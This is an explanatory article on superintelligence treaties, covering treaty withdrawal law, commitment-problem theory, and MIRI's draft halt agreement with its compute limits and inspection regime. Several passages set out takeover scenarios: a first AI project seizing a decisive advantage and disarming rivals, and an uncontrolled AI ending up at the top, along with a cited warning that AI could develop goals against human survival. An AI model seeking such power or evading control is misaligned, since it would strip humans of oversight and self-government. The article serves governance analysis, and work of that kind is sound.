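# Treaties on governing superintelligence and the problem of withdrawal

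## How states join and leave treaties, and where superintelligence agreements stand

A treaty on superintelligence would be a binding agreement between states on whether anyone may build AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, and on who controls it if someone does. No such treaty is in force. Some proposals call for a halt treaty, which would forbid development towards superintelligence until certain conditions hold. Others call for a joint project, in which several governments own and oversee one AI programme, or for an agreement to meet and decide later. The drafters of any of these agreements have to settle what happens when a party leaves.

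Suppose five states ratify an agreement to share control of superintelligence. Each keeps its own laboratories, and the first to build a superintelligent system must place it under a board on which all five sit. Three years later, one of them succeeds. It is open with inspectors about the system, but it sends the other four governments a letter announcing that it is leaving, as a clause near the end of the treaty allows, and that its obligations to them will end after a few months.

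When strong states have left treaties in the past, the remaining parties have usually kept some leverage over them, because the departing state still wanted trade, bases or votes. With superintelligence, the remaining parties might have no leverage. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that its holder can get its way against all others and keep doing so. Whether superintelligence would give a state such a lead is disputed. If it would, the five states have what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because everyone can see that one side will later have both the power and the incentive to break it. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, lists a version of this problem among the hurdles for agreements on advanced AI. According to the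 paper, even states that negotiate in good faith may struggle to keep the original terms for sharing AI's benefits enforced over time.

### How a treaty binds a state

A state usually signs a treaty first, to show other governments that it intends to join. It takes on the full obligations when it ratifies the treaty, by formally confirming its consent after getting whatever approval its constitution requires. In the United States, this is normally a two-thirds vote of the Senate. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it.

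Most of the rules described below come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Its basic rule, in Article 26, is that parties must perform in good faith every treaty in force between them. No police force enforces this rule. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that great powers would face only minor material pressure to comply with a limit on AI, and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He adds that reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI continue to gain from trade with states without it, but he is uncertain whether they will.

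China joined the Vienna Convention in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, so the rules for an American exit from a treaty depend largely on which of the Convention's rules are also customary law, which binds states because they have long treated it as binding. American officials accept much of the Convention as customary law, but the legal scholar Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, calls the customary status of its exit rules an open question, while noting that at least one commentator insists they are customary.

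### Withdrawal, breach, suspension and expiry

Withdrawal is an act by which one party ends its own membership in a treaty. Lawyers also call it denunciation, and Helfer treats the two words as equivalent. When a party withdraws from a treaty between two states, the treaty ends for both. A treaty among many states normally continues without the state that left, and under Article 55 it does so even if fewer parties remain than were needed to bring it into force.

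That default could hurt the parties to a halt treaty. If the leading state withdrew, the treaty would still bind the other parties but not the state they most feared, at least until they gave notice too. Drafters can avoid this by setting a minimum membership below which the treaty lapses, or by requiring particular states to ratify before it enters into force, as in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Commentators assume that a treaty with such a requirement would end if one of those states withdrew.

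Breach means violating a treaty while still bound by it. Unlike correct withdrawal, it is unlawful, and the other parties may lawfully respond. A state trying to withdraw can easily commit a breach through accident or impatience. A withdrawal that ignores the treaty's conditions has no legal effect, so a state that then stops complying is still a party and probably in breach. In the five-state case, a government that shut out the common board on the day it sent its withdrawal letter would be breaking the treaty until the notice period ended.

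Suspension pauses some or all of a treaty's duties without ending the treaty. The parties can agree to it, or the text can provide for it. Expiry happens automatically when the treaty reaches its end date. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but a state close to building superintelligence need only wait for it. Finke raises a related worry that AI developers who expect no renewal could spend the treaty's final period preparing to expand as soon as it lapses.

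Finke also looked at how comparable treaties end, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate. None sets out conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse once its purpose was achieved. Their drafters mainly provided for a party that wants to withdraw before then.

### The Vienna Convention's rules on exit

Under Article 54 a state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent after consulting one another. Under the Convention, the only exits are those it lists and those in the treaty, although in practice treaties also lapse through disuse. In the five-state case, the leading state is unlikely to get the others' consent, because they would lose their share of control, though they might agree if offered something in return. Otherwise the leading state depends on the treaty's exit clause.

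If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 applies. States are presumed to have no right to withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state relying on either exception must give twelve months' notice.

The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the Convention, split over what "the nature of the treaty" means. One member, Humphrey Waldock, proposed lists to cover treaties that don't mention exit. States could leave commercial treaties, alliances, agreements on technical or scientific co-operation and the founding treaties of international organisations. They could not leave treaties that fixed a boundary, made peace or brought about disarmament. The lists divided the Commission and did not make it into the final text, but Helfer sets them out, and they give an awkward result for AI. A halt treaty looks like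 disarmament, so states could not leave it. A joint project looks like scientific co-operation run by an international organisation, so members could leave, even though this is the proposal under which a departing state might take the most capability with it.

States have disputed whether a party can leave a treaty that has no exit clause. In 1997, for example, North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has none. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could withdraw, partly because related treaties of the period had exit clauses, which in its view showed that the omission was deliberate. Negotiators who want a superintelligence treaty to be permanent would do better to say so in the text than to leave it to inference.

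Two more rules limit the effects of withdrawal. A state can withdraw only from the whole treaty unless the parties have agreed otherwise, so it could not quit the chapter on shared control and keep the one that guarantees its supply of chips. Under Article 70, withdrawal frees a state from future performance but does not undo the rights, duties and legal situations that past performance has created. If the leading state had given the common board a copy of an earlier model, leaving would not by itself entitle it to get the copy back. It would also remain responsible for any breach it committed before leaving. Withdrawal would, however, end a promise to share the next year's profits, because that is future performance. Article 70 is a default, so the parties can specify that particular duties continue after a state leaves.

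### Whether superintelligence is a change of circumstances

Article 62 of the Convention bars a party from leaving a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, with a narrow exception. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. If the treaty has no exit clause, or a slow one, this exception may look like the leading state's best argument, since few changes would be more fundamental than the arrival of superintelligence. The state would still have to meet all three conditions.

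The leading state has a plausible argument that it meets the second requirement. It might say that it agreed to share control because the five were roughly level, and would never have signed had it known that it would finish far ahead. That could well be true.

The leading state would find it much harder to show that the change was unforeseen. States that sign a treaty about who controls superintelligence have foreseen superintelligence, and a clause on what the first to succeed must do shows that they also foresaw one party succeeding first. The International Court of Justice was strict on a similar point in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. Hungary argued that environmental knowledge had advanced since the treaty was signed. The Court did not accept that such developments had been completely unforeseen, and it noted that the treaty's provisions allowed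 the parties to take account of them. A state trying to leave a superintelligence treaty with regular reviews and technical updates would be open to the same answer. Its best reply is that the parties foresaw the technology but not the form it took, such as a jump from rough parity to overwhelming superiority within weeks. That reply is weak, though not absurd, because people have discussed such a jump for decades.

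The third requirement is no easier to meet. Success does not change the duty to place the system under a common board. The states must now give up far more to perform it, because the system has turned out to be worth far more. But in a 1973 case about Icelandic fishing limits, the Court had required that a change make performance essentially different from what the state had undertaken, and the five states had undertaken to hand over something valuable.

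The article's second paragraph also bars a state from relying on a change that results from its own breach. Under a halt treaty, a state that built superintelligence could not cite that as grounds for leaving, since building it would be the breach. The bar would also apply to a member of a joint project that had run its own secret programme.

Finke suggests a more plausible use of Article 62, in which a state outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have. In this case no member has breached the treaty, and the absence of a serious outside rival may well have been a basis of their consent. The duty to hold back also changes in meaning if holding back gives an outside state the lead. But Article 62 requires that the change was unforeseen, which is hard to claim about a danger that scholars describe in print before the negotiations begin. Careful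 drafters would also provide for it in the text.

Article 62 is also slow, so a government that wanted to leave quickly would look for an exit clause instead. A state invoking Article 62 must normally notify the other parties and give them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. If they object, it must seek a settlement by peaceful means.

### The parts of an exit clause

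The usual model for withdrawal clauses in arms control is Article X of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which lawyers call a supreme-interests clause. A party may withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of those events.

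The most important word in the clause is "decides", because it lets the withdrawing state judge for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger, and nobody has the authority to overrule it. Others can complain that the state judged in bad faith, and they have done so. Finke mentions the continuing disagreement over whether North Korea's exit from the NPT was legitimate. In the five-state case, a leading state invoking such a clause would be in the odd position of citing its own success as the extraordinary event. It would probably argue that the treaty itself is the danger, because it now obliges the state to give rivals some control over the most powerful technology in existence.

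The required statement gives the other parties some information and records the state's reasons for withdrawing. The state must name events related to the treaty's subject, so a tariff dispute would not qualify. Drafters of an AI treaty could require more, such as a final inspection or a technical account of the capability that prompted the withdrawal. A state that no longer cared about its reputation might still submit only a short, vague statement.

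Notice to the Security Council puts the matter before the body with the widest powers to act on a threat to peace. The United States and China, the two states furthest ahead in AI, are permanent members and can each veto such action.

Finke recommends a notice period of four months. In his scenario, a state outside the agreement that had been well behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building the data centre to house them. The members' withdrawal would have to take effect before that state overtakes them. The shortest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre, the largest current scale, is twelve months, but the fastest anyone has completed a frontier facility is about four. A four-month notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that the political scientists Koremenos and Nau analysed, but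 it is a month longer than the NPT's.

Finke's calculation is about protecting members from an outsider, for which a short notice period is better. In the five-state case, the remaining parties need protection from a member that withdraws, so they would want the period to be as long as possible. Finke takes the American lead over China to be about seven months. A state that far behind could give notice on the same day as the leader and still be months behind when both notices ran out. Since one period cannot serve both purposes well, a treaty could have a short one for when an outsider is catching up and a longer one for any member whose systems have passed a stated threshold. The longer period would bind only a state still willing to wait.

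Governments change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and Finke expects them to prefer agreements they could plausibly leave. If leaving is too hard, some will refuse to join, and a member that badly wants to leave becomes more likely to cheat.

### Where things stand in December 2026

States have not concluded a treaty on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledged in November 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist. The one binding text on AI more generally, the Council of Europe's convention, opened for signature in 2024. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit how capable AI may become.

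Governments have discussed the subject much more since then. It dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His administration's domestic approach that month was an agreement with company executives, which *UN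 chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes as resting mainly on self-regulation.

Shortly before, Harold Hongju Koh, a Yale professor who was the State Department's Legal Adviser from 2009 to 2013, and Beatrice Walton had argued that the warnings from technology executives require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), they wrote that international lawyers, as well as governments, have a duty to respond.

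On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call is a political declaration, so signatories can leave without an exit clause or notice.

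Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to produce a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. He was speaking at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also urged an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. The next day he described the framework to the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) lists common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards those risks require. "Framework" can mean a treaty or something much looser. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take over the work.

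The talks that matter most for any future treaty are between the United States and China. During Xi Jinping's state visit in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The Chinese record, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes both commitments. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development.

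The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and it announced that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026) reported. American officials now use the phrase, or "SI", for AI in general, including systems already on the market, while the Chinese record uses "AI". An American statement about guardrails for SI is therefore not evidence that the two countries are discussing limits on superintelligence in the stricter sense.

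Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The one substantive point to emerge was that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before the meeting, the US had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

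*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that Beijing has published little about the Shenzhen discussion. It also cites an article published that week in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, which warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. One China specialist called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and readers disagree about whether it signals a change of policy. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

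## The view that no treaty can hold a state with decisive capability

Sceptics expect that if the talks between Washington and Beijing ever produced a binding treaty on superintelligence, it would hold only until one party gained a decisive strategic advantage. In the simplest version of their argument, the other parties by definition could not make a state with that advantage keep the agreement. Delaney makes this argument briefly in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*. He thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain such an advantage.

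The argument from definition is sound, but it applies only after one state has gained decisive capability, and it leaves open whether that state would want to break the treaty. Political scientists who study the causes of war have a theory that explains how a coming shift in power can ruin an agreement before the shift happens, even between governments that want peace and hide nothing from each other.

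### Why a rising state's promises carry little weight

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that could foresee its likely result would both be better off agreeing to a similar settlement without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach such agreements. One of his answers is that states conceal their strength and bluff about their resolve. Another is the commitment problem, which can arise even when they conceal nothing.

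A state that will be much stronger than its rival in a few years would gladly promise today to stay moderate, because the promise might spare it a war. Once it is stronger, it will have the means and the incentive to demand more, and no authority above the two states can stop it. The declining state can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it still has a fair chance of winning.

In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. It can have this fear without thinking its rival greedy or dishonest, since any government in the rival's position would have the same incentive to go back on the deal.

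Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, partly because a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans and so endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised to hold back there, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Whatever Russian leaders had originally intended, a stronger Russia would have pushed further because Austria-Hungary would have had to give way. This problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

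Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism underlies several apparently different kinds of conflict. Each involves a large, rapid shift in power. To buy off a state that is strong today, the rising state would have to make concessions over a long period, but partway through it would become strong enough to stop. It can credibly offer only what it would still be willing to hand over once it is that strong. If this is less than the other state could get by fighting now, bargaining fails.

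The problem is worse when the states are bargaining over a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and a bloody war followed. According to Fearon, one of the Finns' main reasons for refusing was their fear that he would use the islands to press for more. A government that closed its own AI laboratories in return for a share in someone else's project would be making a concession of this kind. Its engineers would disperse, and it would have less to bargain with when the terms were renegotiated.

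### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two states are dividing something worth 100 in total, such as the gains from advanced AI. They divide 10 now and 90 later, after the leading state has pulled far ahead. Each side loses 10 if they go to war, and the winner takes everything not yet divided. The other state would win a war now with probability 0.5, but a later war with probability 0.05. Both governments know all of this.

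If the weaker state fights now, it can expect half of 100, less the 10 it would lose by fighting, which makes 40. If it chooses peace, it can receive at most the whole 10 now. Later, it could expect to win only 4.5 by fighting (5% of 90) and would lose 10 in doing so, so it would accept nothing rather than fight. The leading state, which by then sets the terms, would have no reason to give it anything. Peace is therefore worth at most 10 to the weaker state, so it attacks.

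| Outcome | Weaker state | Leading state |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 40 | 40 |
| Peace, with nothing secured for later | 10 | 90 |
| Peace, with 30 secured for later | 40 | 60 |
| An even split that both sides keep | 50 | 50 |

War leaves the two states with 80 between them instead of 100, and each would have preferred the even split. The leading state would like to promise that split, and the weaker state would like to believe it. But the promise prevents war only if the weaker state can count on at least 30 of its later value, however strong its rival becomes. Together with the 10 due now, that makes peace worth 40 to the weaker state, the same as war.

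The example assumes that the weaker state gets nothing later, which may seem too harsh. Powell's method also allows for the most generous case, since a strong state can credibly concede anything that leaves it no worse off than fighting. Here a later war would be worth 75.5 to the leading state (95% of 90, less 10), so it could concede up to 14.5 of the 90. Peace would then be worth 24.5 to the weaker state, still well short of 40.

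Writing the promise into a treaty changes none of these figures, so the treaty has to add something that will still matter once the leading state is ahead. This gives the leading state its own reason to look for ways to bind itself, such as placing assets in escrow. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments.

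### Whether the result would be war or submission

The example ends in war because war does the weaker state fairly little damage. If that state lost 40 by fighting instead of 10, fighting now would be worth only 10 to it, no more than peace. It would then gain nothing by attacking and could let its rival pull ahead, so the treaty would still fail, but without a war.

Let *d* be the share of the disputed value that a war would destroy. In Powell's model, if both states care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining state fights when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a fifth of the value, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If war would destroy half or more, no fall is large enough, because the threshold is at least 100 points. A nuclear war between the United States and China would presumably destroy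 at least half.

Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over superintelligence. Policymakers may dismiss the danger as science fiction until it is too late, and an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

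So the sceptical view of treaties depends on the later collapse in the weaker state's position, from 0.5 to 0.05 in the example, and not on a prediction of war. Fearon himself doubts that AI would cause such a collapse between nuclear powers. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that a state able to destroy some of its rival's cities would remain dangerous to invade and could still resist coercion over its vital interests.

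### Why states might sign sincerely and still break the treaty

Governments could have good reasons to agree to share power while the race is undecided. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of getting everything. The first fifth would provide security and a high standard of living, and each further fifth would add less. Two rivals unsure which of them would win could therefore both want a binding deal to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits.

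Once superintelligence exists, the uncertainty that made the deal attractive is gone. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the winner will no longer have an incentive to share. The other parties therefore cannot take much comfort from a state's sincerity when it signs. Its negotiators may have meant what they said, because the deal was in their country's interest at the time.

### Reputation and repeated dealings

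Most treaties survive without anyone to enforce them, because the parties expect to need each other again. If one government breaks a trade agreement, the others can raise their tariffs the next year and will be slower to sign anything else with it. Delaney describes this kind of ostracism as the main penalty for breaking a treaty, but one that restrains states only slightly.

The threat of retaliation works only if the injured party will still be able to retaliate. Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Meeting every day for years does not make them safer, because a man who co-operates until the other cheats will be dead the first time it happens.

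In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI. They ask how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, though most of the logic would apply to any leading state. A state with a decisive advantage might no longer need other countries' goodwill, and its voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain from it.

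A good record of compliance is also weaker evidence of a state's intentions than it normally would be. A state that planned to dominate the others would have good reason to keep its agreements until it had the capability, since an early breach might provoke an attack. For years, it could behave exactly like a state that intended to comply permanently.

### The power shift and type shift problems

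Patell and Guest divide the difficulty into two parts. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks heavy today may look small to a state that has since gained superintelligence. Suppose a treaty fined a departing state a sum equal to 5% of its current annual output. If superintelligence then multiplied that state's economy by ten, the fine would amount to only 0.5% of its output. In their model, a penalty restrains an aggressive state only if it is at least as large as everything the state would gain by exploiting its advantage. If the gain is lasting dominance over the rest of the world, it is hard to think of a large enough penalty that a government would agree to in advance.

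Patell and Guest define a state's "type" as how much it would want to use a decisive advantage against its rivals. The type shift problem is that this can change. Standard models of signalling assume that a state's type stays fixed, but elections and appointments bring in new people, and those already in office can change their minds. The government that signs a treaty on superintelligence may not be the one in power when someone builds it. Rivals may also suspect that the prospect of dominance will change the people close to getting it, since no official has ever held power on that scale.

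Patell and Guest calculate how much doubt a rival can tolerate. Let *c* be the rival's loss from a preventive war, and *V* its loss if the leading state later turned on it. Even if the rival fully trusts the leading state's present government, it will hold back from war only if the chance of a change for the worse is no greater than *c*/*V*. If subjugation would be ten times as bad as a preventive war, a chance of just over 10% is enough to make the rival attack. If the war would be nuclear and almost as bad as subjugation, the rival will tolerate a great deal of doubt, but the treaty will have done nothing to reduce the danger it still faces.

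Fearon's commitment problem arises even if governments' motives never change. The possibility that they will change (type shift) is an additional reason for distrust, because a penalty large enough to deter today's government may be too small to deter a more ambitious successor.

### How the first project could come to rule

The theory so far treats the leading state as one country among others, only stronger. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes an outcome in which the first successful project governs everyone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and the author presents the note as work in progress.

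The argument starts with who would control an AI system within the project that develops it. If developers can reliably get the system to pursue the aims they choose, they must decide what those aims are, probably in a written constitution for the system. Somebody has to interpret the constitution when it is unclear and approve any changes to it, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. By default, the board would therefore control the system and the later systems that the AI helps to build.

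AI then improves AI in a self-reinforcing cycle, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. If the explosion is large enough, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and the project pulls far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage unless others restrain it quickly. Forethought suggests that the project might then be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, rapidly build its own army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. It calls these possibilities speculative. The project might still give power back, for instance by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but that would be its own choice.

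Whether this happens depends on the intelligence explosion, which would give the project more power if it were faster, lasted longer and didn't require outside help. Forethought acknowledges that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be, and argues only that an extreme case cannot be ruled out. It also lists less dramatic outcomes, in which bottlenecks slow AI progress or competitors soon catch up.

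The chance that a project ends up ruling also depends on what kind of organisation runs it. A private company is the least likely to do so, because its government starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A government project has no such authority above it, but other countries could still obtain access to its models by threatening war or cutting off components essential for making chips. This pressure is less likely to work against a group of governments, which would have more force and fewer potential adversaries outside, and might include the whole chip supply chain. This is a problem for supporters of a joint project, because adding members gives more countries a say but leaves fewer outside that could restrain the project if it broke its promises to them.

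Forethought's scenario would change the form of the commitment problem. In Fearon's account, states cannot trust each other because no government stands above them. Here there would be such a government, but it would be one of the parties to the treaty or a body that some of them controlled. The other parties would have to take their complaints about that government to the government itself. Rendall and colleagues describe this kind of change as a move from anarchy to hierarchy, and add that if the developers failed to control the AI, the AI itself might end up at the top. The dominant power would then not be a state that a treaty could bind.

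### Whether a winner would keep its word anyway

The leading state might keep its promises because doing so would take so little of its wealth. Suppose superintelligence raised its annual output from 100 to 1,000, and a treaty entitled the other parties to a tenth of the result. The state would hand over 100 and keep 900, nine times its earlier output. Patell and Guest also think that breaking its promises would still do some damage to its reputation. A state that subjugated the others would have to rule as a tyrant, when it could have outgrown them peacefully and been admired. They think this is probably not enough on its own to make a promise credible.

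The reply shows a weakness in the worked example, which assumes that the leading state wants all of the later 90. A government that already had more than it could use might not bother to take the rest.

How much this helps depends on what the state has promised. A promise of money is the easiest to keep. Sharing control is harder, because a board of five governments could forbid the leading state to use its system as it wished. Letting other countries build their own systems could be the hardest, since the state might lose its lead. Patell and Guest allow for this risk in one version of their model, where an aggressive winner fears that restraint will give its rivals time to catch up.

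The winner also has to keep its promise through every change of leadership, and a single breach might be impossible to reverse. If the chance of a government breaking the treaty were 2% each year, the chance of a breach within thirty years would be about 45%.

The treaty could also weaken gradually without anyone deciding to break it. Fearon's account of Russia suggests that when the parties disagreed about what a clause required, the others would have to accept the leading state's reading. Over the years, these concessions could leave the treaty without any real content.

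Still, a reasonable hope that the winner will be generous has some value before the race is over. In the worked example, suppose that the leading state promised 45 of the later 90, and that the weaker state saw a two-thirds chance that it would keep its word. The promise would be worth 30, just enough to prevent the war. Patell and Guest expect reassurance to be easier in practice than in the hardest case, because rivals will be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to gain one and whether it would want to use that advantage against them. States might therefore have good reason to sign a treaty based on a guess about the winner's character. If the guess were wrong, the treaty alone would give them no way to make the winner keep its promises.

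## The view that a treaty must stop anyone from building superintelligence

In the worked example, the agreement failed because one state could foresee its chance of winning a war falling from 50% to 5%. Supporters of a halt treaty want to prevent that fall. If nobody builds superintelligence, the weaker state can defend itself next year about as well as it can now, so it needs no promise about how its rival would behave once dominant. It still needs to know that the rival is keeping to the halt, which inspectors can help verify. On this view, if a treaty lets one party reach decisive capability and then requires it to share, the requirement comes too late to bind that party.

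Many others support a halt mainly because nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot". The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that governments worried only about stability between states might also support a halt.

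The two reasons lead to different behaviour. A government that fears only a rival's dominance would most like to keep building while its rival stops, but one that also fears losing control of its own system has a reason to stop too.

### What the MIRI draft forbids

The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the working limits apply to the amount of computation used to train a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps.

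| Training computation | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

Any unauthorised development that breaks these limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser does not have to prove the developer's intent. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling this low because developers cannot predict a new model's abilities before they train it. People could keep using existing models.

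Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count more easily than they can track software. The draft's unit is the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the ceiling. Each party would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than that on its territory and bring it into declared facilities. Inspectors there could install cameras, measure power use and re-run samples of the declared work to check that the chips were running old models and not training new ones. If the inspectors could not tell, the operators would have to switch the chips off.

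The draft also has inspectors track new chips from the factory onward. This is feasible because the supply chain depends on so few companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, which would give other states a reason to join. The Executive Council, the treaty's governing body, could also cap total chip production so that no party could stockpile enough to race ahead soon after leaving.

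A state might still hide some chips. Intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but Scher and colleagues are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 would be hard to find. A thousand H100s would reach the prohibited level in about 12 days. A state might therefore break the limit in secret, but a single run at that level would produce a model weaker than the leading ones of 2025, unless the state had also found much better methods.

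That possibility is why the draft would limit research, which is its most controversial part. Developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of capability, because their algorithms improve. Article VIII would ban or monitor work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across scattered sites and on more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable. They admit that a handful of people exploring a different approach on ordinary computers might escape notice.

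### Two governments with vetoes

The Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China. It would act only by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. The technical body's director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval. Neither government could therefore loosen the limits alone, which would help protect them if one government changed its mind.

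The Council's consensus rule also lets the United States or China block a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory, or a formal finding that it violated the agreement. The draft therefore does not rely on the Council to catch cheating by its own members. Each of the two governments runs its own verification effort through its intelligence agencies, and the technical body must give both of them everything it learns. If China blocked an inspection, the United States would draw its own conclusions and decide how to respond. The draft permits protective actions against a suspected project, including military action as a last resort.

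Abecassis, one of Scher's co-authors, compares the agreement to a defensive alliance between former enemies who face an urgent common threat. The comparison suits the arrangement of the Council, since such allies co-operate closely while continuing to spy on each other. Such an alliance lasts only while both members think the common threat is worse than the threat from each other, and the Council's arrangement depends on the same judgment.

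### Leaving the MIRI agreement

The agreement has no end date. Like the NPT, it lets a party withdraw if that party decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party must give the technical body 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT, but it does not have to say what the events were.

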